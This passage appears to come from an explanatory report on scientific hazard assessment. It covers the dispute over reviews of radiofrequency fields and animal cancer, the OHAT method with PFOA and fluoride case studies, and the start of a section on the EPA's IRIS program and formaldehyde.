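In practice, findings with two positive bioassays were rated "high" and findings with one were rated "moderate". Six of the eight positive results come from two experiments, one on rats and one on mice, that the US National Toxicology Program published in 2018. The other two come from a rat study at the Ramazzini Institute in Italy and a 2004 study by Anderson and colleagues.

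The National Toxicology Program exposed rats' whole bodies to radiofrequency fields at 1.5, 3 or 6 watts per kilogram (W/kg), a measure of how much energy each kilogram of the body absorbs per second. At the highest dose, 5 of 90 male rats exposed to one kind of phone signal and 6 of 90 exposed to another developed malignant heart schwannomas, which are tumors of the cells that wrap nerves, compared with none of the 90 control rats. These counts come from *Methodologically solid and analytically rigorous* (2025), a reply to critics by Mevissen's team.

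### Pooling the same studies

In March 2026, Belenki and three colleagues at BfS published their own analysis. They pooled the studies they considered similar enough, following the review's original protocol, and got an odds ratio of 3.3 for glioma (95% CI 0.46 to 23.84) and 9.11 for malignant heart schwannoma (1.51 to 54.84). Australia's radiation protection agency, ARPANSA, summarized the analysis in its *Commentary on the systematic review of radiofrequency field exposure and animal cancer* (2026).

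For a tumor this rare, the odds ratio is roughly how many times as common the tumor is in exposed animals as in controls. The glioma interval ranges from half as common in exposed rats to 24 times as common, so the data can't show whether the fields raise or lower the risk. The schwannoma interval lies entirely above 1, which points to an increase of anywhere from about 50% to more than fiftyfold.

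Intervals get this wide when tumors are few. If 5 of 90 exposed rats and 1 of 90 controls have a tumor, the odds ratio is 5.2, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 46. With ten times as many rats and the same tumor rates, the ratio would be the same but the interval would narrow to 2.6 to 10.4. Most of the uncertainty in the smaller experiment comes from the single control tumor, since another 90 control rats might easily have had none or three.

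The upper limit of the interval is 52 times the lower limit for glioma and 36 times for schwannoma, far above OHAT's tenfold threshold for concern. According to ARPANSA, both GRADE and OHAT recommend lowering the rating by two levels for intervals this wide. Belenki and colleagues did so, which lowered the rating from "high" to "low".

Taking off two levels seems right for glioma. It is more debatable for schwannoma, because the purpose of hazard identification is to determine whether the fields can cause the tumor at all, and an interval that starts at 1.51 excludes "no effect". Someone who cares only about that question could reasonably take off one level and rate the evidence "moderate".

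But that lower limit depends on a few animals. Five of the 90 rats in one exposed group developed schwannomas, and none of the 90 controls did. If the fields had no effect, all five tumors would occur in the exposed group by chance about 3% of the time. If one control rat had also developed a schwannoma, at least five of the six tumors would occur in the exposed group by chance about 11% of the time.

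### Can reviewers pool different rats?

Mevissen's team gave several reasons for not pooling results. Laboratories use different species and strains, feed and house the animals differently, and start exposure at different ages. Some place the antenna near the head, while others fill a whole chamber with the field. Because animal experiments are small, researchers keep conditions as uniform as they can within each one. The team argued that this makes results differ more between laboratories than they usually do between human studies.

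The team also objected to pooling relative risks, because they depend on how common the tumor is in untreated animals. Suppose a dose causes tumors in an extra 5% of animals in two experiments, but one strain never gets the tumor naturally and the other gets it 5% of the time. The relative risk is infinite in the first experiment and 2 in the second. The National Toxicology Program's schwannoma data have this problem, since no control rat had the tumor.

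The team replaced relative risk with the benchmark dose, here the dose estimated to cause the tumor in an extra 1% of animals. For heart schwannoma, the two positive studies gave 1.92 W/kg (95% CI 0.71 to 4.15) and 0.177 W/kg (0.125 to 0.241). Both studies indicate that the fields cause the tumor, but the dose estimates differ about elevenfold and their intervals don't overlap. The team did not lower the rating for this inconsistency.

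Careless pooling produces misleading results. Pinto, Ardoino and colleagues (2023), in *In Vivo Studies on Radiofrequency (100 kHz–300 GHz) Electromagnetic Field Exposure*, pooled 23 animal studies and rated the evidence for an effect on tumors as low or inadequate. Mevissen's team replied that Pinto and colleagues had mixed species, sexes and signals, and had treated exposed groups that shared a control group as separate studies. If an experiment compared five exposed groups with the same 90 control rats, the analysis would count those rats five times, as if there were 450, and the confidence interval would be too narrow.

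Two Norwegian researchers, Else Nordhagen and Einar Flydal, made a similar complaint about the WHO review of pregnancy in animals and called for its retraction. The team behind that review pooled the study results, and two of its members, James McNamee and Andrew Wood, also worked on Mevissen's review.

Jos Verbeek, a physician who coordinated the WHO reviews, takes the opposite view. He told Microwave News that reviewers should preferably draw their conclusions from a pooled estimate whenever a review includes at least two sufficiently similar studies, and that this applies to animal studies too. Reviewers don't have to pool every study. For example, the Navigation Guide's team pooled mouse studies of PFOA but not rat studies.

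Mevissen's team is right about the 52 studies as a whole, but its case is weaker for the few two-year rat bioassays. The team told Belenki and colleagues that reviewers can't compare rats of different strains in a meta-analysis. Yet it made a comparison of its own when it treated positive results from different laboratories' rats as support for one another. If a null result in one strain is no evidence about another strain, a positive result in one can't do much to confirm a positive result in the other.

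### Does a null study cancel a positive one?

The team replied to that objection that animals differ, so a substance can cause tumors in male rats even if it doesn't in female mice. It also wrote that tumors often appear only in male animals, and that heart schwannomas rose with dose in females too, though not significantly. OHAT's handbook supports part of this, since OHAT reviewers generally don't lower a rating for inconsistency if they can trace the disagreement to species, timing or another feature of the design.

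Any two experiments differ in some way, so a determined reviewer could use this reasoning to explain away every null result. Mevissen's team didn't go that far. It rated down the evidence for four of the six tumor sites because it couldn't explain the disagreement.

BfS also raised the problem of multiple testing. Only one of 16 liver studies found a significant increase in hepatoblastoma, the liver tumor for which the evidence was rated "moderate". If each study had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive in 16 studies would be 1 − 0.95<sup>16</sup>, or about 56%. For other liver tumors, three studies found an increase and three found a decrease.

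The objection is much weaker for heart schwannomas. They occurred in 0.8% of untreated male rats in earlier National Toxicology Program experiments, so a group of 90 should have fewer than one on average. About one such group in 1,100 would have five or more by chance.

Exposed rats lived longer, which complicates the comparison because older rats get more tumors. In the National Toxicology Program's study, 50% to 62% of exposed males survived to the end, compared with 28% of controls. If living longer doubled the expected tumor rate, five or more tumors would turn up in about one group in 60, which is not so remarkable in an experiment with 12 exposed groups of rats and many organs to examine. Mevissen's team points out that the program's statisticians corrected for survival.

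Comparison with earlier control groups can also weaken a finding, and BfS accused Mevissen's team of using such comparisons selectively. In the mouse experiment, only 2% of the controls had lymphoma, while earlier control groups had averaged 16%, with a range of 10% to 36%. The rates in all the exposed groups fell within that range, and the National Toxicology Program itself called the lymphoma evidence equivocal. Mevissen's team noted the low control rate but still rated the evidence "moderate".

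The team did use earlier controls to reanalyze the 2004 study, and so found a significant upward trend in one kind of glioma. BfS could not tell which earlier control animals the team had used, or how many. The "high" rating for glioma depends on this reanalysis. Without it, the brain would have only one positive bioassay, like the four sites that the team rated "moderate".

BfS also found the bias ratings inconsistent. The team had marked down 23 studies for not reporting blinding during exposure, but not the National Toxicology Program's or the Ramazzini Institute's studies, which didn't report it either. In its reply to other critics, the team defended letting pathologists know which animals were exposed when they first examine the tissue, since pathologists who don't know may miss subtle changes. Many toxicologists hold this view, but it doesn't apply to the staff who handled the cages.

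### The protocol, the pressure and the corrections

The editors of the journal's special issue, who included Verbeek, Zeeb and WHO's Emilie van Deventer, singled out Mevissen's team in their introduction for departing from its 2022 protocol, which had named relative risk as the main way to combine results. They wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether the team's method is valid.

The team replied that the protocol had set conditions for a meta-analysis and that no group of studies met them, which may justify not pooling. But it did amend the protocol in other ways, replacing relative risk with the benchmark dose and adding a rule that only long-term bioassays could justify a "high" rating. It listed its amendments in a supplement with the review, as good practice requires, and said they didn't materially affect the conclusions. The decision to set null results aside can explain the two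 "high" ratings, but the added rule can't, because it made that rating harder to reach.

Mevissen told the Swiss news site Infosperber in January 2026 that WHO had interfered. She said WHO's expert on systematic reviews had wanted to take over the meta-analysis and choose which studies were eligible. "We constantly had to defend ourselves," she said. She later identified the expert to Microwave News as Verbeek, who replied that WHO's meetings on the reviews are confidential and gave the general view on pooling quoted above.

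Outsiders can't check either version without records of those meetings. An editor's job includes pressing a team to follow the method it registered, but not choosing the team's studies. Verbeek was simultaneously coordinator of the reviews, editor of the issue that published them, and a member of the group now writing WHO's report.

Other participants also had ties. Kurt Straif, a member of Mevissen's team who used to run IARC's monograph program, sits unpaid on an advisory committee of the Ramazzini Institute. Ken Karipidis, who led a letter criticizing the review, is vice chair of ICNIRP, the commission that writes international exposure guidelines. Microwave News' *RF Animal Cancer Review Is #1* (2026) identifies BfS as ICNIRP's main sponsor.

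The German commentary came with a long list of errors in the review, and according to ARPANSA, Mevissen's team conceded many of them. The team posted a corrected version on July 14, 2026, and said the corrections did not significantly change its results or conclusions. Its dispute with BfS over how to combine the studies was separate from those errors.

### Two new rat studies

In January 2026, Japanese and Korean researchers published a pair of experiments meant to check the American rat results. Imaida, Kawabe and colleagues (2026) report the Japanese experiment in *The International Collaborative Animal Study of mobile phone radiofrequency radiation carcinogenicity*. They used male rats of the same strain and one of the same phone signals. Exposure at 4 W/kg began in the womb and continued for two years, in ten-minute bursts over more than 18 hours a day. One control group lived in identical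 chambers with no field (sham exposure), and another lived in ordinary cages.

They found no significant increase in any tumor. One rat in each group had a heart schwannoma. Gliomas appeared in one of the 68 exposed rats, none of the 70 sham-exposed rats and two of the 70 caged controls. The Korean team used the same protocol and also found no significant increase.

In *Korean and Japanese studies agree that radiofrequency exposure does not cause cancer* (2026), ARPANSA praised both studies' blinding and control of exposure, and argued that Mevissen's team could no longer attribute conflicting results to differences in design. That is mostly right, since the strain and the signal match those in the American study, but the dose differs. The Japanese team chose 4 W/kg because 6 W/kg had raised the rats' body temperature in the American study, and heat might itself affect tumors. Mevissen's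 team could therefore still attribute the disagreement to dose and keep its rating. In its reply to Belenki and colleagues, the team also argued that for rare cancers only positive results should count. Under that rule, no number of null studies could lower the rating, which is a good reason to reject the rule.

The Japanese result is good evidence against an effect as large as the American one, but weak evidence against a smaller one. If 4 W/kg caused heart schwannomas in 6.7% of rats, as in the worst-affected American group, a group of 68 would contain one case or none only about 5% of the time. If it caused them in half as many rats, that would happen about a third of the time. The Korean study strengthens the evidence against both, but ARPANSA accepts that groups of 70 may be too small to detect small increases in rare tumors. Another ARPANSA commentary, *Swiss Expert Group (BERENIS):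 WHO-commissioned Systematic Reviews Show No Health Risks* (2026), wrongly says that the two studies had "ruled out" the risk of cancer in exposed rats.

Critics have other complaints. Microwave News calls the project "NTP Lite" and says it did not go according to plan. With only one dose, researchers can't look for a trend across doses. A faulty amplifier cut the Japanese rats' exposure to roughly half the target for about four weeks, a small part of the two-year study. Imaida and colleagues say they did not intend a direct replication. Survival differed here too, with 65% of exposed rats and 43% of sham-exposed rats reaching the end of the study. Longer survival would tend to produce extra tumors in the exposed group, but no excess appeared.

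### What the human reviews found

Karipidis and colleagues reviewed the studies of people in two parts. James Lin, a critic of the WHO reviews, summarizes the 2024 part in *Health and safety practices and policies concerning human exposure to RF/microwave radiation*. For that part, Karipidis and colleagues reviewed 63 papers published between 1994 and 2022 and found no link between mobile phones and glioma, meningioma, acoustic neuroma, or tumors of the pituitary and salivary glands. For the three most studied tumors, risk did not rise with years since first use or with total time on calls. According to BERENIS, they had moderate confidence that phones don't cause tumors of the brain and head. The second part, by Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues (2025), covered less studied cancers, such as leukemia and thyroid cancer. They again found no link, but their confidence was generally low.

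Critics object that pooling masked evidence of harm. IARC had classified the fields as possibly carcinogenic in 2011, relying heavily on the Interphone study and on Swedish studies by Lennart Hardell's group. Microwave News argues that Karipidis and colleagues diluted these findings by including a large Danish cohort that IARC had judged uninformative. A study that misclassifies phone users can have this effect by pulling the pooled average towards no effect. Melnick and colleagues (2025), in *The WHO-commissioned systematic reviews on health effects of radiofrequency radiation*, concluded that the 12 reviews give no assurance of safety.

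Selecting different studies gives a different answer. *Interpretation of Epidemiological Studies* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of only the case-control studies with results for long-term phone use, which produced an odds ratio of 1.22. Patients' faulty memories can create a false link in such studies. The researchers also doubt that phones start gliomas, since these tumors take more than 20 years to develop in adults and most must have been present before the patients had phones. They suggest that phone use might speed up a tumor already growing, so that doctors find it earlier.

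*Health risks of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields and the World Health Organization's programme* reports that glioma became slightly less common among New Zealanders aged 10 to 69 between 1995 and 2020, while mobile phones spread to almost everyone. Trends like this make a large effect on people very unlikely, but they could miss a small effect or one with a long delay. The paper also cites an international study of 899 children with brain cancer and 1,910 without, which found no increased risk.

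The animal and human findings can both be right. The American rats absorbed up to 6 W/kg over their whole bodies for two years, 75 times the Australian limit of 0.08 W/kg for the public. Phone users' exposure, by contrast, is concentrated near the head.

The December 2025 report from BERENIS, the Swiss expert group, does not seem to support ARPANSA's claim that the group found Mevissen's methods flawed. BERENIS repeated the Mevissen team's reasons for not pooling. It called it questionable to pool animal and cell studies without considering how similar they are, as it thought most of the other reviewers had done. It also noted that the evidence for tumors in rats rests on two large bioassays. Overall, it judged the evidence "insufficient and too ambivalent to draw firm conclusions" about people, though it saw hardly any sign of substantial harm in the human studies. It recommended keeping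 Switzerland's current precautionary limits.

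## From certainty ratings to five hazard conclusions: the OHAT method

The teams that graded the radiofrequency studies disagreed about how certain the animal evidence is, but neither rating settles whether the fields can harm people. In the last three of the OHAT method's seven steps, reviewers use such ratings to reach one of five conclusions about the hazard to people.

### Certainty and level of evidence

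In step five, reviewers group the studies of an outcome by how many of OHAT's four design features they have, and rate each group separately. Four cohort studies might receive a moderate rating and two surveys a low one. Reviewers carry the highest rating forward, so weaker studies don't lower it. They then consider related outcomes together, because weak evidence that a chemical increases infections, for example, can support stronger evidence that it lowers antibody levels.

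In step six, reviewers translate the rating into a level of evidence for or against a health effect, depending on which way the studies point:

| Certainty | Level of evidence if studies show an effect | Level of evidence if studies show no effect |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Evidence of no health effect |
| Moderate | Moderate | Inadequate |
| Low | Low | Inadequate |
| Very low, or no studies | Inadequate | Inadequate |

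### The matrix

In step seven, reviewers look up the levels of human and animal evidence in a matrix to find a hazard label. Each label is short for a phrase such as "presumed to be a hazard to humans", and OHAT uses the labels only for harms other than cancer.

| Human evidence | Animal evidence low | Animal evidence moderate | Animal evidence high |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Known | Known | Known |
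| Moderate | Suspected (since 2019, sometimes presumed) | Presumed | Presumed |
| Low | Not classifiable | Suspected | Presumed |

If one kind of evidence is missing or inadequate, reviewers treat it as low. High-level animal evidence alone is therefore enough for "presumed", and high-level human evidence alone is enough for "known".

The fifth conclusion, "not identified as a hazard", is outside the matrix. Reviewers can reach it only if they have high certainty that the substance has no effect in people and the animal studies also provide evidence of no effect.

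### Why a clean result is so hard to get

Rooney and colleagues require high-certainty evidence for a conclusion of "no effect" because proving a negative is difficult. This requirement is stricter than it looks, since human observational studies start at moderate certainty at best and need at least one upgrade to reach high. Two of the usual reasons for an upgrade, a large effect and a dose-response gradient, can't apply when there is no effect.

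Agreement between very different populations can still raise the rating, and so can finding no association despite a bias that should have produced one. The National Toxicology Program gives the example of two observational studies that found no link between vaccination and autism. After a widely publicized report of such a link, parents of autistic children were more likely to remember their children's vaccinations. That should have created a spurious association, so its absence makes the finding of no link more convincing.

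Suppose ten large cohort studies find no extra kidney disease in people who eat a lot of a food coloring, and reviewers rate their certainty moderate. Under OHAT's rules, this evidence is "inadequate". If the animal studies also find no effect, with moderate certainty because few researchers reported blinding, the coloring is "not classifiable", the same label given to a chemical that nobody has tested.

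In the radiofrequency reviews, for example, Karipidis and colleagues had moderate certainty that mobile phones don't cause brain tumors. If OHAT's labels covered cancer, that finding would count as inadequate evidence, and the result would depend entirely on the animal studies. Radiofrequency fields would be a "presumed" hazard under the "high" rating that Mevissen's team gave the evidence on gliomas in rats, but "not classifiable" under the German office's "low" rating.

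The rule protects people from false assurances of safety based on studies that couldn't have detected harm. But it also discards good human studies that found no effect, and reviewers can't express moderate certainty of safety with any of the five labels.

### How mechanistic evidence moves the result

After finding a label in the matrix, reviewers consider any mechanistic evidence, though they can reach a conclusion without it. If cell and molecular studies strongly support the idea that the substance could cause the effect, reviewers may raise the label, for example from "suspected" to "presumed". If the studies strongly contradict it, reviewers may lower the label. Weak or mixed evidence leaves the label unchanged.

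Strong mechanistic evidence might also justify a conclusion of "suspected" without any human or animal studies. The program describes lowering a hazard conclusion as only theoretically possible.

Reviewers have no scoring table for deciding what counts as strong. In its assessment of PFOA and the immune system, the program listed four things that strengthen mechanistic evidence:

- The substance is potent.
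- The response grows with the dose.
- The changes in cells occur at doses no higher than those that cause the health effect.
- Several targets along the same biological pathway respond.

Four other factors weaken it: unexplained inconsistency, risk of bias, publication bias, and doubts about whether the pathway or the concentrations apply to people. The review team and its advisers still have to make the judgment, and the program said in its handbook that it was still working on a more structured approach.

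### The 2019 changes

In March 2019 the program revised two parts of the method. One concerned harms for which reviewers have moderate-level human evidence but little or nothing from animals. They may now choose between "suspected" and "presumed", depending on how likely new studies are to change the conclusion:

| Human studies | Suspected | Presumed |
|---|---|---|
| One good study | Several populations, but small groups or a small effect | No example given |
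| A few good studies | Small groups or a small effect | A large effect, or a small effect in large groups |
| Many studies | A small effect, with some inconsistency | A small effect, found consistently |

This fixed a problem with harms that animals model poorly. A strict reading of the matrix would have limited the conclusion drawn from human evidence because there were no useful animal data. But it also makes the label depend on a prediction similar to the one reviewers already made when rating certainty in step five. Reviewers can now judge evidence too uncertain to rate "high" and still unlikely to change, which is a fine distinction to maintain in practice.

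The other revision concerned how reviewers combine outcomes, types of study and exposures. When several exposures share a source, as the pollutants in traffic exhaust do, reviewers first rate each one separately. They may then rate them together if each could cause the harm independently and the harm depends on exposure. Reviewers can use mechanistic evidence to decide whether to do so, which means this evidence can affect the certainty rating as well as the final label.

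### A clear case: PFOA and vaccines

The National Toxicology Program's *Immunotoxicity Associated with Exposure to Perfluorooctanoic Acid or Perfluorooctane Sulfonate* (2016) applies all seven steps to PFOA and PFOS. The team included 33 human studies, 93 animal studies and 27 studies of cells or mechanisms. The strongest evidence was that the chemicals weaken the antibody response, the body's production of proteins that recognize a particular germ or vaccine.

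Six studies had measured antibodies in vaccinated people. Four were prospective, including a Norwegian study of about 50 children, a larger study of children in the Faroe Islands, and a study of 403 adults from the contaminated part of the Ohio Valley. The other two were surveys, one of about 1,100 American teenagers and one of 12 Danish volunteers. People with more PFOA in their blood tended to have fewer antibodies against some vaccines, though not all.

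The reviewers initially rated certainty as moderate for the prospective studies and low for the surveys, and found no reason to change either rating. They therefore rated the human evidence as moderate.

The reviewers initially rated certainty in the seven animal studies as high. They lowered the rating one level for risk of bias, then raised it back to high because antibodies fell further as the dose rose. Moderate human evidence and high animal evidence lead to a hazard conclusion of "presumed". The mechanistic studies neither supported nor contradicted the effect, so they did not change the conclusion. The same steps led to the same conclusion for PFOS.

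The label would fall from "presumed" to "suspected" only if both ratings dropped. If the reviewers had not added a level for dose-response, the animal evidence would be moderate, but the label would still be "presumed". If they had rated the human evidence low, the high animal evidence would have been enough by itself to keep the label.

That could happen if reviewers decided that antibody levels are only an indirect sign of illness and took a level off both kinds of evidence. A consultancy came close to this argument in *Comments Regarding the Systematic Review*, a submission on the draft. It wanted a lower label partly because there was little evidence that the chemicals make people less resistant to disease. It also objected that the animal studies had a serious risk of bias, but under the matrix "presumed" doesn't depend on restoring the lost level. The question about illness is harder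 to settle. The program classed the antibody response as a primary outcome because it predicts overall immune function well, but a reader who wants evidence of more infections will find it weaker.

Other immune outcomes ended in other cells of the matrix. Rooney, in *Immunotoxicity Associated with Exposure to Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) or Perfluorooctane Sulfonate (PFOS)*, a set of slides, gives the ratings for PFOA:

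| Outcome | Human evidence | Animal evidence | Label from the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker antibody response | Moderate | High | Presumed |
| Hypersensitivity, such as asthma | Low | Moderate | Suspected |
| Autoimmune disease, such as ulcerative colitis | Low | No studies | Not classifiable |

The draft had rated the animal evidence on hypersensitivity high, but outside reviewers persuaded the program to lower it to moderate. With the human evidence rated low, that change moved the hazard conclusion from "presumed" to "suspected". The program's overall conclusion that PFOA is presumed to be an immune hazard depends on the antibody evidence, with weaker support from the other outcomes.

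### A hard case: fluoride and children's IQ

Fluoride protects teeth, and about two-thirds of Americans get water with fluoride added. The US Public Health Service recommends 0.7 milligrams per liter (mg/L). Some groundwater naturally contains much more. WHO's guideline limit is 1.5 mg/L. The EPA's enforceable limit, meant to prevent a painful bone and joint disease, is 4 mg/L.

The program began reviewing fluoride's effect on the brain after the Fluoride Action Network, which campaigns against fluoridation, nominated the topic. In 2016 the program published a review of animal studies, which found low to moderate evidence that fluoride harms learning and memory. According to the National Academies, few of those studies had tested levels near 0.7 mg/L. The program then expanded the review to include human studies.

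In drafts of September 2019 and September 2020, the program concluded that fluoride was "presumed" to be a hazard to children's cognitive development. By then the reviewers had decided that the animal studies were too poor to use, so the label depended on human evidence of moderate certainty. The program had changed its rules for that situation six months before the first draft.

The program asked the National Academies to review both drafts. The first committee concluded in 2020 that the program had not adequately supported the label, but added that this didn't mean the label was wrong. The second found that the revised draft contained a lot of evidence but "falls short of providing a clear and convincing argument" for its assessments. According to the American Fluoridation Society (2024), which supports fluoridation, the Academies also told the program to make clear that nobody could use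 the document to draw conclusions about exposures as low as those from fluoridated water.

The program responded by removing the hazard step, taking out the meta-analysis for separate publication, and retitling the document a "state of the science" review. Five outside experts reviewed the new version, and the program planned to publish it in May 2022. Its director, Rick Woychik, postponed publication and had a working group check how the staff had answered their critics. The working group judged 42 of the 325 answers inadequate. In May 2023 the program's scientific advisers accepted the group's report and urged the program not to delay further. The program published the review 15 months later. HealthDay's *Government report links excessive fluoride in water to lowered IQs in kids* (2024) reports that Woychik told the Associated Press it had been imperative to make every effort to get the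 science right.

### What the final monograph found

The National Toxicology Program's *NTP Monograph on the State of the Science Concerning Fluoride Exposure* (2024) covers 72 studies of fluoride and children's IQ, none of them from the United States:

| Studies | Number | Number linking more fluoride to lower IQ |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 19 | 18 |
| Low quality | 53 | 46 |

Of the 18 high-quality studies that found a link, three followed children over time and 15 were cross-sectional. They came from five countries.

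Chance is very unlikely to explain that pattern. If each high-quality study had been equally likely to point either way, at least 18 of the 19 would link fluoride to lower IQ only about once in 26,000 tries. A bias that the studies share could explain it, such as confounding by arsenic in the same wells or by poverty in the villages that rely on them. The certainty rating therefore depends on how well the researchers dealt with such factors.

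The rating also depends on the level of exposure:

| Exposure | The program's finding on children's IQ |
|---|---|
| Above about 1.5 mg/L in drinking water, or a similar total from all sources | Moderate certainty of a link with lower IQ |
| 0.7 mg/L, the recommended US level | Too little data to tell |

The reviewers used WHO's guideline of 1.5 mg/L as a convenient marker of "higher" exposure, not as a threshold they had found in the data. In 2020 about 1.9 million Americans had community water with at least that much natural fluoride. The reviewers had only low certainty about other effects on children's development and about effects on adults' cognition. An update covering studies up to October 2023 left the main rating unchanged.

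The meta-analysis, led by Kyla Taylor of the program, appeared in *JAMA Pediatrics* in January 2025. Across 59 studies that compared groups of children, the groups with higher fluoride exposure scored 0.45 standard deviations lower, or nearly 7 points on a typical IQ scale. In 13 studies that measured individual exposure in children or their mothers, IQ was 1.63 points lower for each additional 1 mg/L of fluoride in urine. In the studies with a low risk of bias, it was 1.14 points lower.

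At fluoride levels below 1.5 mg/L, Taylor's team still found the link for fluoride in urine but not for fluoride in drinking water. Urine reflects fluoride from toothpaste, tea and food as well as water, so it may be the better measure of what children absorb, but it doesn't show how much of the effect, if any, comes from drinking water.

### In court

In September 2024, a month after the monograph appeared, Edward Chen, a federal judge in California, ruled that fluoridation at 0.7 mg/L poses an unreasonable risk to children's IQ. The Fluoride Action Network and other groups had sued the EPA under TSCA after it rejected their petition to ban the practice. Chen had put the case on hold for years to wait for the program's review, and he relied on it heavily. *Fluoride Exposure and Neurodevelopment and Cognition*, a public talk given that December (Taylor, Bucher and Rooney, 2024), covered the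 ruling and the monograph's role in it.

The missing hazard label made little difference to the outcome. The EPA's own expert accepted that fluoride is hazardous at some level of exposure, so the dispute was about dose. Chen started from the EPA's usual practice of requiring a tenfold margin between a harmful level and the level people receive. The monograph's 1.5 mg/L is only about twice the 0.7 mg/L in American tap water. A court can find a risk unreasonable because the margin is too small, even if no one has shown that 0.7 mg/L lowers IQ, and Chen didn't claim to be certain that it does.

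The ruling required the EPA to act but let the agency decide how. The EPA appealed in January 2025, and later that year Utah and Florida became the first states to ban fluoridation.

### What the label would have added

Dropping the label "presumed to be a hazard" made the finding more precise in one respect. OHAT's reviewers ignore dose when they identify a hazard, so the label would have applied to fluoride in general, and many readers would have taken it as a conclusion about tap water. The final monograph's rating applies to a range of exposure, and the reviewers state that they did not assess fluoridation alone.

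But the monograph does not settle whether the association is causal. OHAT's handbook applies certainty ratings to associations and explains that "a causal relationship is implied". The National Toxicology Program's web page *Fluoride Exposure* tells readers that an association does not prove cause and effect. Both statements concern the same four-level scale. To assign a hazard label, the program would have had to decide whether it thought fluoride lowers IQ.

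European reviewers avoided this ambiguity when they adapted OHAT's method to assess an insecticide. In *Statement on the active substance acetamiprid*, they rated their certainty that the association was causal and translated each level of certainty into a range of probabilities.

Anyone with the handbook can also work out roughly which label the program left off. Human evidence of moderate certainty, combined with inadequate animal evidence, leads to either "suspected" or "presumed", depending on whether new studies would probably change the conclusion. Three more years of studies did not change it, which favors "presumed", but the National Academies' doubts about how the program argued its case are a reason for caution.

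The California Dental Association's *National Toxicology Program releases systematic review on fluoride exposure* presents the program's findings as reaffirming that fluoridated water is safe, although the program had said only that it lacked the data to judge. Campaigners against fluoridation cited the same review in court as evidence of danger.

OHAT's method offered a better solution than removing the label. After identifying a hazard, the program can issue a separate "level of concern" that accounts for people's exposure. It could have called fluoride a suspected or presumed hazard, expressed concern about children whose water exceeds 1.5 mg/L, and said that it couldn't judge the risk at 0.7 mg/L. This would have required a more convincing argument than either draft contained, but it would have separated the question of whether fluoride can lower IQ from whether tap water does.

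### The program in 2026

OHAT, formerly an office, is now a group within a branch of the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, which houses the National Toxicology Program (NTP). The method is still in place, and in August 2026 the NTP's *OHAT Handbook* page still listed the March 2019 version as the latest. In November 2026 the NTP website described the fluoride evaluation as completed.

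The program shows little sign of still issuing hazard labels. Its monograph series began in 2011, and the fluoride review, published in 2024, was the eighth. In that review, the program still said that its evaluations either reach hazard conclusions or characterize the extent of the evidence, so it has kept the option of using all seven steps.

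## The EPA's IRIS program and its reviews by the National Academies

The National Toxicology Program dropped its hazard label for fluoride after two critical reports from the National Academies. The National Academies also reviewed the EPA's Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) at least five times between 2011 and 2023, including two reviews about formaldehyde. IRIS's methods improved so much that one committee recommended them to other EPA programs. The EPA's leadership ended the program in April 2026.

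### Hazard conclusions and toxicity values

The EPA created IRIS in 1985 as an internal database so that its offices would judge chemicals more consistently. Congress never wrote it into law. IRIS staff did the first two of the four steps of risk assessment and published results from each.

Hazard identification produced a hazard conclusion, a judgment on whether a chemical can cause a particular harm. Dose-response assessment produced toxicity values, the numbers that regulators use to calculate limits. A reference dose is a daily intake that is probably safe over a lifetime, and a reference concentration is the equivalent for air. A unit risk is the extra lifetime chance of cancer from each microgram of the chemical in a cubic meter of air (µg/m³).

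| | Hazard conclusion | Toxicity value |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can it cause this harm? | How much harm does a given amount do, or how much is probably safe? |
| Formaldehyde, 1989–90 | Probable human carcinogen | Unit risk of 13 in a million per µg/m³; reference dose of 0.2 mg per kg of body weight a day |
| Formaldehyde, 2024 | Causes three kinds of cancer when inhaled | Reference concentration of 7 µg/m³ |

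Under the 1989 unit risk, air with 10 µg/m³ of formaldehyde would cause about 13 extra cancers among every 100,000 people who breathed it all their lives. If the unit risk were ten times smaller, the estimate would fall to about one, but formaldehyde would still be classified as a probable human carcinogen.

Assessors usually derive a reference concentration by dividing an exposure level from a study by several factors that allow for uncertainty. Suppose rats show slight liver damage from a solvent at 300 µg/m³. Assessors might divide by 10 in case people are more sensitive than rats, by another 10 to protect the most sensitive people, and by 3 because few researchers have studied the solvent, which gives 1 µg/m³. If the true factors were 3, 3 and 1, the result would be about 33 µg/m³. Each of the larger factors is a reasonable precaution, but together they make the reference concentration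 about 33 times stricter.

Regulators relied heavily on these values. *EPA Moves to Dismantle the IRIS Centralized Chemical Risk Assessment* (Targ, Leopold and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's analysis, lists cleanups of contaminated land, limits on toxic air pollutants and drinking water goals among their uses. State agencies put the values into their own rules, and the news organization ProPublica reports that countries without the money to assess chemicals themselves also used them.

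### The 2010 draft on formaldehyde

Manufacturers use formaldehyde in plywood, glue and permanent-press fabric, and smoke contains it. The human body also makes it, so every tissue contains a little. In June 2010 the EPA released a draft IRIS assessment of formaldehyde, roughly 1,000 pages long, and asked the National Academies to review it. The Academies then published their reports under the name of the National Research Council.

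The National Research Council's *Review of the Environmental Protection Agency's Draft IRIS Assessment of Formaldehyde* (2011) supported one of the draft's main conclusions about cancer and objected to others:

| Effect | The 2011 committee's view of the draft |
|---|---|
| Cancers of the nose, nasal cavity and nasopharynx (the upper throat) | Agreed that the evidence of causation was sufficient |
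| Cancers elsewhere in the airways | Disagreed that the evidence was sufficient |
| Leukemia and related cancers | The draft's argument did not support its conclusion |
| Damage to the nervous system | The draft overstated the evidence |
| Reproductive harm in women | The studies showed a "suggestive pattern", not a "convincing relationship" |

Inhaled formaldehyde reacts almost entirely where it first touches the body. In rats and mice, it damages the lining of the nose, the cells multiply to repair the damage, and tumors can grow after long exposure. Exposed workers also have higher rates of cancer in the same area.

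Leukemia is harder to explain because it starts in the bone marrow. The committee thought inhaled formaldehyde was unlikely to reach the blood intact, except perhaps at concentrations that overwhelm the body's ability to break it down. The draft suggested that blood-forming cells might pick up damage while passing through vessels in the nose, but there was no experimental evidence for this. The animal data were weak, and the studies of people were inconsistent.

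The committee objected that the EPA had no clear framework for deciding what counts as a cause, and that the agency's conclusions therefore seemed to rest on a subjective view of the data. It did not rule out that formaldehyde causes leukemia, because it had not reviewed all the evidence. Over the previous decade, earlier committees had found similar problems in other IRIS assessments.

### Reform by review

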